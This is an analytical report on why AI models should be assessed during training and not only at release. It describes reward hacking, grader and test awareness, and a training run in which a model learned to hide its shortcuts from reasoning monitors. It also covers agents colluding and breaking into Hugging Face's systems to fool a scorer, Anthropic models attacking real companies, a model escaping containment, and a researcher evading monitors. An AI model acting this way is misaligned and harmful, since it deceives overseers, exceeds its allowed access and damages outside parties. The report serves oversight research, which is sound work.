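*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* compares three versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3: an early reinforcement learning checkpoint, a late one, and the released model. In the test, each model received user instructions that called for one answer and a hint that a different answer, an odd number, would earn a reward. The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than the other two, and it did so consistently when the testers reworded the instructions.

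The late checkpoint sometimes followed the hint even when the prompt said that doing so would be misaligned, or that a person would review its reasoning. It often concluded in its written reasoning that the threat of review was a bluff. It also worked out a hint written in a notoriously hard-to-read programming language. But it did not follow the hint when the testers labelled the reward as a "cost" or "loss", so it was not obeying every hint it saw.

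Testing only the released o3 would have shown a lower rate of this behaviour and missed the earlier peak. In the discussion of these results, one participant argued that later safety training had mostly fixed the problem for the right reasons. Another replied that o3 still cheated in real use and had partly learned to recognise tests of its alignment. The task was artificial, so these results do not measure how often any of the three versions would cheat on real work.

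### Awareness of graders and tests

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it does in ordinary use, which would make it look safer than it is. Researchers testing o3 noticed that it mentioned alignment tests more often in its reasoning as reinforcement learning went on. Anthropic later studied a related tendency, grader awareness, in which a model in training takes account of how its work will be scored.

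Anthropic checked whether a version of Mythos 5 showed awareness of a grader while it was being trained on coding tasks. Staff picked 50 random tokens from the model's text in each episode and used a tool that describes the model's internal activity at each token in words. A Claude model then judged whether the descriptions showed awareness of a grader and, if so, whether that awareness was passive (the model only registered that a grader existed) or exploitative (the model shaped its work to satisfy the grader).

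Both kinds became more common over successive snapshots, mainly in tasks that Anthropic had classed as easy to exploit by pleasing the grader. Passive awareness rose more. A separate monitor that read only the model's written reasoning also found an increase but flagged far fewer episodes. The description tool can produce false results, so Anthropic checked it against a second method of reading the model's internal activity, and the results broadly agreed.

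Grader awareness seems to have had only minor effects on behaviour. When Anthropic staff suppressed the internal signals of it, the model less often flagged small decisions as judgement calls or announced that it had followed the user's instructions, but the content of its solutions changed little. Grader awareness was low in transcripts from Anthropic's own use of the model, so a developer that looked only at ordinary use would have seen little of it. Anthropic warns that it studied a somewhat different version of Mythos 5, and that the final model may have developed differently.

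Open models let outside researchers make similar comparisons. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined four training stages of Olmo 3, from the base model to the finished reasoning model. The base model's internal activity already differed between test prompts and ordinary ones. Post-training made this difference more stable, and it was almost identical across the three later stages.

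The same study covered six models, and their answers rarely mentioned a test. An AI judge gave at least 93.9% of answers the lowest score for test awareness. Artificially strengthening the internal signal raised that score by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3, so the signal can influence what a model writes. The signal may still partly reflect differences in style between test prompts and ordinary ones, rather than awareness of being tested.

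Comparisons between released models show that awareness of being tested can rise from one version to the next, but they don't show when in training it rises. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 said it was being tested significantly more often than earlier models did, and that this had only modest effects on its behaviour. Anthropic found a high level of awareness in Mythos 5, but no sign of a dramatic increase over earlier models.

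### A training run that taught a model to hide its shortcuts

A model's written reasoning is one of the easiest places to look for a change in disposition during training. In *CoT Monitoring* (March 2025), OpenAI described using an older model, GPT-4o, to read a frontier model's reasoning as it trained. The monitor looked for reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task properly. It caught this much more reliably than a monitor that saw only the model's actions and outputs.

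Google has since reported a case in which a model's written reasoning became a worse guide to its behavior as training went on. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model could then avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing less about them.

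Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during the run, while signs of reward hacking in its solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

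Judging by the other figures, the model was probably still mentioning many of its shortcuts by the end, but in fewer or vaguer words. The 61% fall is therefore unlikely to be a fall in openly discussed shortcuts, although it is sometimes described that way. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and mentioned 89 of them. If shortcuts increased in line with the signs of them, it took 126 by the end, mentioning 80 and hiding 46. Mentioned shortcuts would have fallen only from 89 to 80, while hidden ones would have risen from 11 to 46.

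A tester who read only the final model's reasoning might have taken the scarcity of such language as a good sign. Comparing the reasoning with the solutions would have revealed that the reasoning omitted more than a third of the shortcuts, but not that this share had tripled, or why. More frequent testing alone would not have been enough, because a tester who read the reasoning at every checkpoint but never checked the solutions would have seen what looked like steady improvement.

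Google could identify the cause because it had results from the whole run, a way to detect shortcuts from the solutions alone, and a second run for comparison. The run was small and not part of any production model, so it shows that the effect can occur but not how common it is. Google uses the case to explain why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Dragan and Popa report that Gemini 4 Argon tried to game its grading in rare cases during training, but did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it to do so.

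A model can also change what it writes in its reasoning when asked to. Cheng noted in October 2026 that Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at this than any current model, and that nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark did not yet exist. If developers keep old checkpoints, they can test them when better methods appear.

### What a gap between tests can hide

If a capability never declines, a good test of the final model sets an upper limit on what every earlier checkpoint could do. In that case, if the final model cannot break into a network even with strong elicitation, no earlier checkpoint in the same run could either. Capabilities do sometimes decline, as AISI found when newer models did worse than older ones on some tasks, but a large and lasting gain will usually still be there at the next test.

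A test of the final model sets no such limit on dispositions. Suppose a training run lasts 90 days, and the model is prone to deceiving its testers only from day 40 to day 50. Tests on days 30, 60 and 90 would miss it. If the ten-day period could begin at any time, tests 30 days apart would have a one in three chance of falling within it. At least one weekly test would always fall within it, but that test would still have to be good enough to detect the deception.

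If later training removed the tendency, users of the released model have little reason to care that it once existed. The tendency would still matter if the company had used the intermediate checkpoint for its own work, or if it survived but the tests no longer brought it out.

### The case for outside assessment of training runs

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (July 2026) addresses the danger that a model's bad disposition survives undetected. Apollo is mainly concerned with scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend while hiding its intentions or abilities. Apollo argues that a scheming model escapes detection only if it is both good at choosing when to misbehave and too obscure in its reasoning for testers to predict what it would do in other situations.

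Midway through training, a model might not yet meet both conditions. It might still write out plans that it later learns to follow without writing them down, or make mistakes that further training corrects. Testers might then catch it scheming at a checkpoint but not at the end of training. Apollo thinks scheming is likely to be substantially easier to detect during training, though it is "very uncertain" about this. It argues that outside assessments would be worthwhile even if easier detection were merely plausible.

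Apollo proposes three levels of access for outside evaluators. At the first level, the evaluator tests checkpoints and needs no access to the training data. The developer could run a fixed set of the evaluator's tests and return the transcripts, or let the evaluator use the checkpoints directly. Apollo prefers direct access because the evaluator can follow up on anything suspicious, but thinks developers could start piloting the simpler option immediately.

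The next level, data inspections, would let evaluators examine the training examples, the tasks and reward systems used in reinforcement learning, and the model's attempts at those tasks. Evaluators might then be able to see where a bad tendency came from. A tendency that comes from one faulty dataset is probably easier for a developer to fix than one that hundreds of tasks encourage.

Process reviews, the third level, examine what the developer noticed during training and how it responded. If a model writes something alarming, the developer might train it on examples of more acceptable reasoning. Each correction could be sensible, but Apollo warns that many rounds of correction could have much the same effect as penalising the reasoning directly. In the accident at Google, a single misplaced penalty had that effect. The gradual effect of many separate fixes would be harder to notice, and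 only a record of the decisions would reveal it.

Apollo Research acknowledges that developers already do some of this. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report has a section on monitoring during training, and it lists as a limitation of its analysis the possibility that capabilities and dispositions change suddenly with scale. Apollo thinks outsiders are still necessary because developers have a commercial reason to fix faults that make a product worse but much less reason to search for hidden ones. Even a thorough internal search would rest on evidence that outsiders could not check.

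Secrecy is a serious obstacle because training methods are among these companies' most valuable information. Apollo separates information that is valuable only in bulk, such as training data, from ideas that someone could pass on in a few sentences. Evaluators could study bulk data on the developer's computers, with limits on how much they could copy out. The main protection for ideas is a confidentiality agreement, which also applies when an evaluator works inside the company. Apollo suggests starting with old training runs, or with the data used between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently.

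The immaturity of the methods may be harder to overcome. Nobody has yet seen a scheming model emerge in ordinary training, so evaluators cannot show that their tests would catch one. They also don't know how much corrective training is too much. The o3 and Google results support parts of Apollo's argument. In one, a tendency peaked before release, and in the other, misbehaviour became less visible in written reasoning, but neither involved a model known to be pursuing a lasting hidden goal.

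Apollo has an interest in the outcome because it plans to carry out these assessments itself. Its argument that they would burden developers less is still reasonable, since tests of a finished model can delay its release, while evaluators can examine checkpoints as training continues. Testing checkpoints would still take computing power and staff time, and a warning near the end of a run could cause a delay if the developer took it seriously. Apollo suggests that early assessments need not be tied to the release schedule. That would make them easier for developers to accept, but a model could then reach the public before the evaluators had finished.

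## What can go wrong before a model reaches the release gate

Tests at the release gate mainly protect the public from customers who might misuse a model and from harm the model might do to its customers. METR compares these tests to crash tests for cars and clinical trials for medical devices. But a frontier model can also harm outsiders while it is still inside the company that made it.

METR's January 2025 essay raised three risks: theft of the weights, misuse by staff, and harmful action by the model itself. All three become more dangerous when capability growth goes unexamined. A developer sets its security and staff access rules according to the capability it has measured, but the possible damage depends on the model's actual capability. If the model is much more capable than measured, the developer may be relying on precautions meant for a model that can't break into well-defended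 networks to guard one that can.

Theft is the hardest of these risks to undo. A company can end the risk from selling a model or using it internally by stopping that use, but once the weights exist, someone can steal them even if the company never runs the model again. METR therefore wants developers to secure their weights before building stronger models. A capability test can help guide that work only if its result arrives early enough. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI required two people to approve access to the weights as of May 2026. Google DeepMind planned a similar rule, and Meta, xAI and DeepSeek had no publicly known rule of this kind.

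On misuse by staff, METR argues that society would probably not want a few individuals secretly deciding how to use an extremely powerful system. Testing can show a company which models need tighter access, but it doesn't stop an employee who already has access. METR's essay gives no real case of theft or staff misuse, so its argument about those risks rests on what a capable model would make possible. Since the essay, models acting autonomously have caused documented harm.

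METR wants companies to keep testing models at the release gate, because those tests can prevent many harms, such as criminals using a public model for hacking or knowledge of weapons of mass destruction spreading widely. It asked for more emphasis on earlier tests, forecasts and internal monitoring because companies were neglecting them by comparison.

### From first staff use to release

Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before it published an evaluation of the model with the announcement on 7 April. Before giving staff access, the company spent 24 hours reviewing the model's alignment, meaning whether it behaved as its developers intended. Anthropic had not held such a review before the internal use of any earlier model. An alignment review is different from a test of hacking ability, and this one covered only the first internal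 version.

The model passed, and staff came to use it widely, often with more freedom and less oversight than they had given earlier models. But Anthropic saw rare cases of reckless behaviour on difficult tasks during testing and early internal use, and some early versions seemed to hide what they had done. Anthropic could have learned from a capability test in February how much damage such behaviour might do, but not how often to expect it.

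OpenAI measured GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability several weeks before release and tightened its controls in response. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI announced that, after tests over the previous few days, it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of its Preparedness Framework. A model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help. OpenAI began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent, including in training and evaluation, and halted internal activities that did not meet its new security requirements.

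OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, two days before the public release. Staff were already using the model, although OpenAI dates the internal rollout only to "weeks before launch". According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra had to pass alignment evaluations and a period of restricted use before staff could use it widely as a coding agent.

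The capability result came after training and some internal work had begun, so OpenAI could not use it to set controls on that earlier work. But it came 27 days before release. If OpenAI had tested Astra's hacking ability only just before release, staff might have spent those weeks using the model under weaker controls.

### What outsiders found inside four companies

Testing a model in isolation can't show how much harm it could do inside a company, because that also depends on what the company lets it access and how closely anyone monitors it. METR studied both factors for its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, which examined whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, including how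 they used those models.

According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

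The agents were probably trying to succeed at an assigned task. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or appear to finish. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken extreme actions to gain lasting power.

A METR researcher also tested Anthropic's defences by spending three weeks inside the company playing a hostile model. He disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but they would have caught him almost immediately if they had also read his notes, much as they can read a model's reasoning. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic's best internal models did little better than chance at telling good plans for evading the monitors from bad ones. The researcher expected the company to catch a misbehaving model within days, or at most weeks.

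These findings cover models from February and March 2026, and METR could make them only because the companies agreed to give it access. A finding about models in March is weak evidence about models that a company begins training in May. METR argues that repeating such assessments at intervals is a more promising way to judge the risks of misalignment than assessing one model at its release.

### The Hugging Face incident

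Two months after METR's report, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. Only a few staff used this model, and OpenAI never intended to release it. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

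OpenAI was already measuring the research model's abilities, though the model was not approaching a release gate. OpenAI had begun reinforcement learning on several new research models, including this one, in May and June. In July it was testing the model on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, with some of the usual safeguards switched off to measure its full ability. OpenAI had already rated GPT-5.6 Sol's hacking ability "High", one level below Critical. It released that model on 9 July, the day after the agents in this round of testing reached the internet. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack despite its rating and release, because the copies under test ran without the released version's safeguards.

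In its technical report, OpenAI gives these dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent exchanging unauthorised messages, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | Responders trace a security alert to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of an internal service, and takes it offline |
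| 7 July | Hacking evaluations resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion |
| 19–20 July | After another alert, OpenAI stops the evaluation and links its agents to the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

OpenAI recognised its role in the first break-in nine days after it happened, and about eight weeks after the first signs of trouble. The leaders handling the 5 July incident did not know about the agents' improvised message board or understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also drew attention to the June decision to let the evaluation continue. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner.

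By the end, agents had run their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories and some other private data. OpenAI's customer data was unaffected.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined what the agents had done and why in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. Some 700 of the agents joined the attack. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake and hoped to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. They recognised that the attack was outside the scope of their task but took part anyway.

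The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and concentrated on 7 to 13 July. They did not examine the earlier events in training or OpenAI's response. OpenAI could redact non-public information, though Wijk and colleagues report no important redactions beyond those they mention. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, including one that had taken part in the hack. They don't believe that agent deceived them, but they couldn't confirm this.

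An earlier capability test would probably not have prevented the attack, because the attack happened during a capability test. Running the same test sooner, with the same weak isolation, might have led to an earlier incident with a less capable model. The immediate faults were in containment and the response to warnings.

Underestimating the models may still have contributed, since OpenAI had designed its controls for the threat as it then understood it. A screening test on a computer with no network connection could have helped staff judge how much isolation the full evaluation needed. But by 5 July agents had already taken over one of the company's own services, which gave staff stronger evidence than a test score would have.

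Earlier measurement might have made more difference to a related break-in. On 19 July, agents running another unreleased model gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research systems. This model came from the same family as Astra, and OpenAI did not conclude until 18 days later that Astra might be at the Critical level. The two models had different post-training, so a score for one would not have shown what the other could do. An earlier score might still have led OpenAI to introduce its August controls sooner.

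Tests of disposition during training might have given a more useful warning. When OpenAI later reviewed a training run that contributed to the research model, it found that attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems and serious cases of unauthorised communication had both become more common as the run went on. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that its monitoring had not covered every training run and evaluation in which models used tools. The review also benefited from hindsight, because OpenAI had improved its monitor's ability to detect the behaviours seen in the incident.

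OpenAI also built a simulated test around the hardest ExploitGym tasks to see whether models would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, run without its production safeguards, tried to attack them in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Sol's result suggests that a targeted test could have revealed the tendency before the attack, but OpenAI designed this one after learning what to look for.

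### Four break-ins during Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported three incidents, and the company's September assessment added a fourth. All four happened during hacking evaluations that Anthropic regularly runs before releasing a model. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in tests built by an outside partner had left the models connected.

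| Model | Outcome | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems | Had tried to abandon the task but could not; Anthropic has studied this case less |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company in four runs and obtained access to several hundred rows of its data | Recognised the company as real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published harmful software that 15 real systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Insisted that it was in a simulation and continued |
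| Internal research model | Broke into one company's application | Eventually accepted that the target was real and stopped |

Anthropic identified the first three incidents on 24 July, although the earliest dated from April. The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January, but Anthropic discovered it only after finding more relevant transcripts in August, so it had released Opus 4.6 on 5 February without noticing the break-in. Two of the affected organisations had not detected the activity either. Anthropic was testing its models, but nobody had reviewed the records closely enough to see what happened. More frequent evaluations would not have fixed that and would have produced more unread transcripts.

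Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. An unexpected jump in hacking ability did not cause them. In the first three, the models used basic methods and did not need to find complex flaws.

At first, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to operational failures than alignment failures. By September it had concluded that the models were also at fault. When Anthropic reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer evidence that the systems were real, the model continued its attack, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

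Anthropic's alignment audits before release had not revealed misbehaviour this severe. They had never included a hacking exercise with no permitted solution and mixed signals about whether the setting was real. When Anthropic later built such an exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Repeating the old audits at every checkpoint would probably still have missed the problem, but one audit with the right scenario could have caught it.

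In a similar case, a Meta model still in development broke into an outside system after a testing company misconfigured its internet access, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on the website of US Representative Ted Lieu. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test by AISI in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after the testers had deliberately given it access.

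Models have also misbehaved during ordinary use by staff. OpenAI recreated some internal sessions in which a model had taken misaligned actions, this time with new safeguards, which caught considerably more of these actions than before. The safeguards still missed some, including a failed attempt to access other employees' machines, which OpenAI judged low severity. In this setting, monitoring the model during use revealed misaligned actions that testing before internal use had missed or had not looked for.

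### Whether release is still the main barrier

Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive of Apollo Research, thinks the release gate comes too late. "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm," he wrote, in a post quoted in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. He expects a capable misaligned model to cause harm during training or internal evaluations.

The 2026 incidents support him on autonomous action, partly because a model may have fewer safeguards inside the lab than after release. Based on retrospective tests, OpenAI believes its production safeguards would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic found that the hacking filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked its first three incidents. Both companies had left such protections off to measure what their models could do. External oversight may also be weaker before release. The Next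 Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the research model responsible for most of the attack.

Better isolation would reduce this danger, but Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, told Axios that relying on it alone was a "losing battle". Agents with the same motives will become better at finding holes in their isolation, so it is important to measure both a model's ability and its disposition before it gets access to a network, even if the network is part of a test.

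Misuse is different because public release greatly increases the number of people who might attempt it. A model that obeys every instruction could cause no incidents during training and then help thousands of criminals after release. Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Mythos* that selling access to Mythos Preview to anyone with a credit card would have given attackers ways into essentially all the world's software. Hobbhahn's remark is about models that misbehave on their own, so it does not apply to misuse.

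Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the general public because of its hacking ability. That limited how many people could misuse the model, but staff had already had access to it for six weeks. During that time, only Anthropic's internal controls could protect against what the model itself might do.

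## Whether gates make the steps between models larger

When a company holds a model back at a release gate, the public can see a larger jump between releases even if the steps between the company's internal models don't change. Gates would make those internal steps larger only if the burden of passing them led the company to start fewer, more ambitious training runs or to submit fewer versions for testing.

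### How the cost of a gate affects the interval

A simple model from inventory management shows how this could happen. It is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose each gate costs K, whatever the size of the improvement it examines. Models improve by g points a month, and holding back one point for one month costs the company h in lost business. If the company submits a model every T months, the backlog of unreleased improvement grows from zero to gT and averages gT/2. The average monthly cost is

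K/T + hgT/2.

A longer interval spreads the cost of the gate over more months but keeps more improvement waiting. The total is lowest when the two parts are equal, which gives

T = √(2K/(hg))

step = gT = √(2Kg/h).

Manufacturers have used the same formula since the 1910s to decide how many parts to make each time they set up a machine. If g is one point a month and h is $1 million, the results are:

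| Cost of a gate | Cheapest interval | Step | Average monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 2 months | 2 points | $2 million |
| $8 million | 4 months | 4 points | $4 million |
| $32 million | 8 months | 8 points | $8 million |

Quadrupling the cost of a gate doubles both the cheapest interval between submissions and the step between models. But small departures from that interval add little to the cost. With an $8 million gate, submitting a model every two months instead of every four would halve the step and raise the monthly cost from $4 million to $5 million. A company might pay the extra $1 million a month to launch before a rival, so its release dates may be poor evidence of what its gates cost.

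Faster progress makes the steps larger even though it brings the gates closer together. If g doubles and the gate still costs $8 million, the cheapest interval between gates falls from 4 months to 2.8, but the step grows from 4 points to 5.7.

Only the part of a gate's cost that is the same regardless of step size favours larger steps. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computation as the model activity it covers. This computation grows with the amount of activity, so the company can't reduce it by bundling improvements. A fixed waiting period of w months doesn't favour larger steps either if development continues during the wait. It adds hgw to the monthly cost at any interval, so the lowest-cost interval stays the same.

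A gate on training, such as the safety documentation that OpenAI wants before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, may work differently. If a small run needs nearly as much paperwork as a large one, developers have a reason to do fewer, larger runs. Lighter assessment of incremental models gives them a reason to do smaller, more frequent runs.

The model's most important omission is that training and internal use can continue while a release waits. Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it, so the company was already getting some value from it. Internal use lowers h, the cost of holding back a release, and the formula gives a longer interval between public releases as a result. The formula does not describe the steps between internal models, which depend on gates inside the company.

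The model also assumes that improvement arrives smoothly and that developers can divide it however they like, but stopping a pretraining run halfway does not produce a product that is half as useful. K and h include only the company's costs, so the model leaves out harm to anyone else. The interval that costs the developer least may therefore not be the safest for the public.

### Evidence from software releases

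Software companies face a similar choice between frequent small releases and occasional large ones. *Accelerate* (Forsgren, Humble and Kim, 2018) examined how approval rules affect that choice, using more than 23,000 survey responses from over 2,000 organisations. Teams that needed approval from a manager or board outside the team released less often and took longer to deliver changes and to restore service after a failure. Their changes failed just as often as other teams' changes. Requiring outside approval only for high-risk changes was not correlated with overall performance.

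A follow-up survey, the *Accelerate State of DevOps Report 2019* (Forsgren, Smith, Humble and colleagues, 2019), found that respondents whose organisations required such outside approval were 2.6 times as likely to be in the lowest-performing group. It found no evidence that more formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes.

These results fit the prediction that burdensome gates lengthen the interval, but they don't show that the gates caused the delays. An organisation may add approvals because its changes keep failing. The surveys also rely on people's reports about their own teams.

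In 2011 Mozilla switched its Firefox browser from major releases a year or more apart to a release every six weeks. *Do Faster Releases Improve Software Quality?* (Khomh, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2012) compared versions from before and after the change. The smaller releases did not clearly improve quality. Mozilla fixed bugs faster, and users did not experience significantly more bugs after release, but the program crashed sooner after users started it.

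The switch also changed how Mozilla tested. *On Rapid Releases and Software Testing* (Mäntylä, Adams and colleagues, 2015) analysed 312,502 runs of 1,547 mostly manual tests across five traditional and nine rapid releases. Testing became more continuous, with smaller peaks before each release. Testers covered a narrower range of features and examined the riskiest ones more deeply. The tests became less diverse and more driven by deadlines. Anthropic had a similar concern when it lengthened its own testing interval in 2024.

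Large batches may be riskier because they affect more parts of a system at once. In *Predicting Risk of Software Changes*, Mockus and Weiss (2000) studied updates to telephone exchange software. To predict which changes would cause failures, they needed to know how widely each change spread through the system and how experienced the developers were. This evidence concerns single changes, so it only indirectly supports smaller releases.

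Evidence from software is more useful for understanding how the burden of getting approval affects behaviour than for judging the safety of AI models. Engineers can usually split a software update into parts and reverse a faulty part within hours, but they can't divide a trained model's new abilities in the same way, and nobody can recall stolen weights. Most failures in the software studies were also visible to users or engineers, whereas a dangerous ability may cause no trouble until somebody uses it. A low failure rate is good evidence that a software team's process works, but the absence of a catastrophe is much weaker evidence that an AI developer's process works, because catastrophes are rare.

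The approval boards in those surveys mostly decided whether to allow a change, while a capability evaluation produces new information about what a model can do. The finding that approval boards did not reduce failures therefore gives little reason to think capability tests are useless. It better supports keeping the tests and cutting the paperwork around them.

### Frequent releases and the fear of a leap

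OpenAI has long argued for releasing AI in small steps. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to understand what is happening and adapt, and lets the company learn from each release and correct its mistakes while they are small. Altman also thought that starting sooner might make later progress slower and safer, because it would leave less of a "compute overhang", a stock of chips that developers could suddenly put to use.

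Frequent releases limit how much progress reaches the public at once, and each one is a chance to test. But they don't limit unexamined capability growth if the company uses much stronger models internally. They can also speed up that growth, because customers provide revenue and data for the next model. If a company releases twice as often but its models improve twice as fast, the steps between models stay the same size.

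Running a released model for users also takes up chips. Siddiqui (2026) reported in Android Authority's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that demand for GPT-6 Astra led OpenAI to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A company that delays a release could use the spare chips for training, so the delay might speed up the capability growth it hides.

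Altman's remark about compute overhang is also an argument against pausing training. During a pause, factories keep making chips and researchers keep having ideas. When training resumes, the developer can use all the new chips and ideas at once, and the next model may be much stronger than the last. Rules that limit only the size of training runs could strengthen this effect by pushing researchers to find methods that get more from small runs.

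How far this happens depends on what the pause stops. Take a developer whose effective compute grows ninefold a year, with chips and algorithms each contributing a factor of three. It normally starts a large run every six months, so each run has three times the effective compute of the one before. Now suppose a six-month pause doubles the gap between two runs:

| What continues during the pause | Effective compute of the next run, compared with the last |
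|---|---|
| Chip purchases and algorithm research at full speed | 9x |
| Chip purchases at full speed, algorithm research at half speed | 6.8x |
| Chip purchases only | 5.2x |
| Neither | 3x |

The pause makes the next step larger in the first three cases. But even in the 9x case, the developer only returns to where it would have been without the pause, in one step instead of two. If the pause slows research at all, the developer falls behind its old trend. Some slowing is likely, because researchers also learn what works from large training runs.

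A training pause can make the next step between models larger without leaving more growth unexamined, because the developer has no stronger model during the pause and testers can use the time to improve their tests. The danger comes when training resumes, since the new run may make a year's worth of progress in a few weeks. After a long pause, the developer should therefore test checkpoints more often than usual, even if it has just finished a thorough review.

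During a pause on release, by contrast, internal models keep improving every six months as before, and the public sees a ninefold step when the company releases the latest one. If the company tests only before release, unexamined growth accumulates throughout the pause.

### The training pauses of 2026

Several pauses in 2026 were too short for published benchmark scores to show their effects. Epoch AI's index has recently risen by 14 points a year, so during each pause it would normally rise by less than its usual error of about two points either way.

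| Pause | What stopped | Length | Usual growth in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment | Two weeks | 0.5 points |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days | 0.4 points |
| Anthropic, November to January | The start of pretraining for its next model | At least six weeks | 1.6 points |

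OpenAI's August pause followed the Hugging Face incident and the first signs that Astra might have reached the company's Critical level of hacking ability. Immediately after the incident, OpenAI had stopped using frontier models in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed these jobs one by one and gave safety research priority in the move to more secure systems.

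Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI's "largest planned frontier reinforcement learning runs" remained on hold after the August announcement, while smaller-scale training and evaluations continued. OpenAI wanted evidence from the smaller runs about the models' behaviour before it went further. This gate may have divided a large step by adding smaller ones before it. It may also have given the company time to design a more ambitious main run. Capability scores from before, during and after the smaller runs could distinguish these effects, which a public release date can't do.

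GPT-6 Astra's four-point gain over GPT-5.6 Sol on the Epoch index is about twice the usual growth for the eight weeks between them, but within the range of measurement error. A two-week pause could account for only a small part of the gain.

The September pause covered more of OpenAI's work. An internal research model had escaped a restricted training environment on 20 September through a gap in the filtering of internet address look-ups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, a Reuters story carried by KSL, dates the incident to 2 September, which fits the pause less well. OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October.

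This pause stopped internal use as well as training, so it was less likely than a release delay to let capabilities grow unexamined. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes using the company's strongest models to look for holes in its containment, so tightening the controls also gave OpenAI new information about what those models could do. But 11 days is too short to show whether progress later caught up. OpenAI also shelved the version between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, so the size of the step between those two public releases would be a poor measure of the pause's effect.

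Anthropic's delay is the clearest case of a company postponing growth as a precaution. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company wanted better security for its model weights and better alignment before training its next generation of models. Axios' Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that no incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues for slowing down but describes stopping AI development altogether as infeasible and undesirable.

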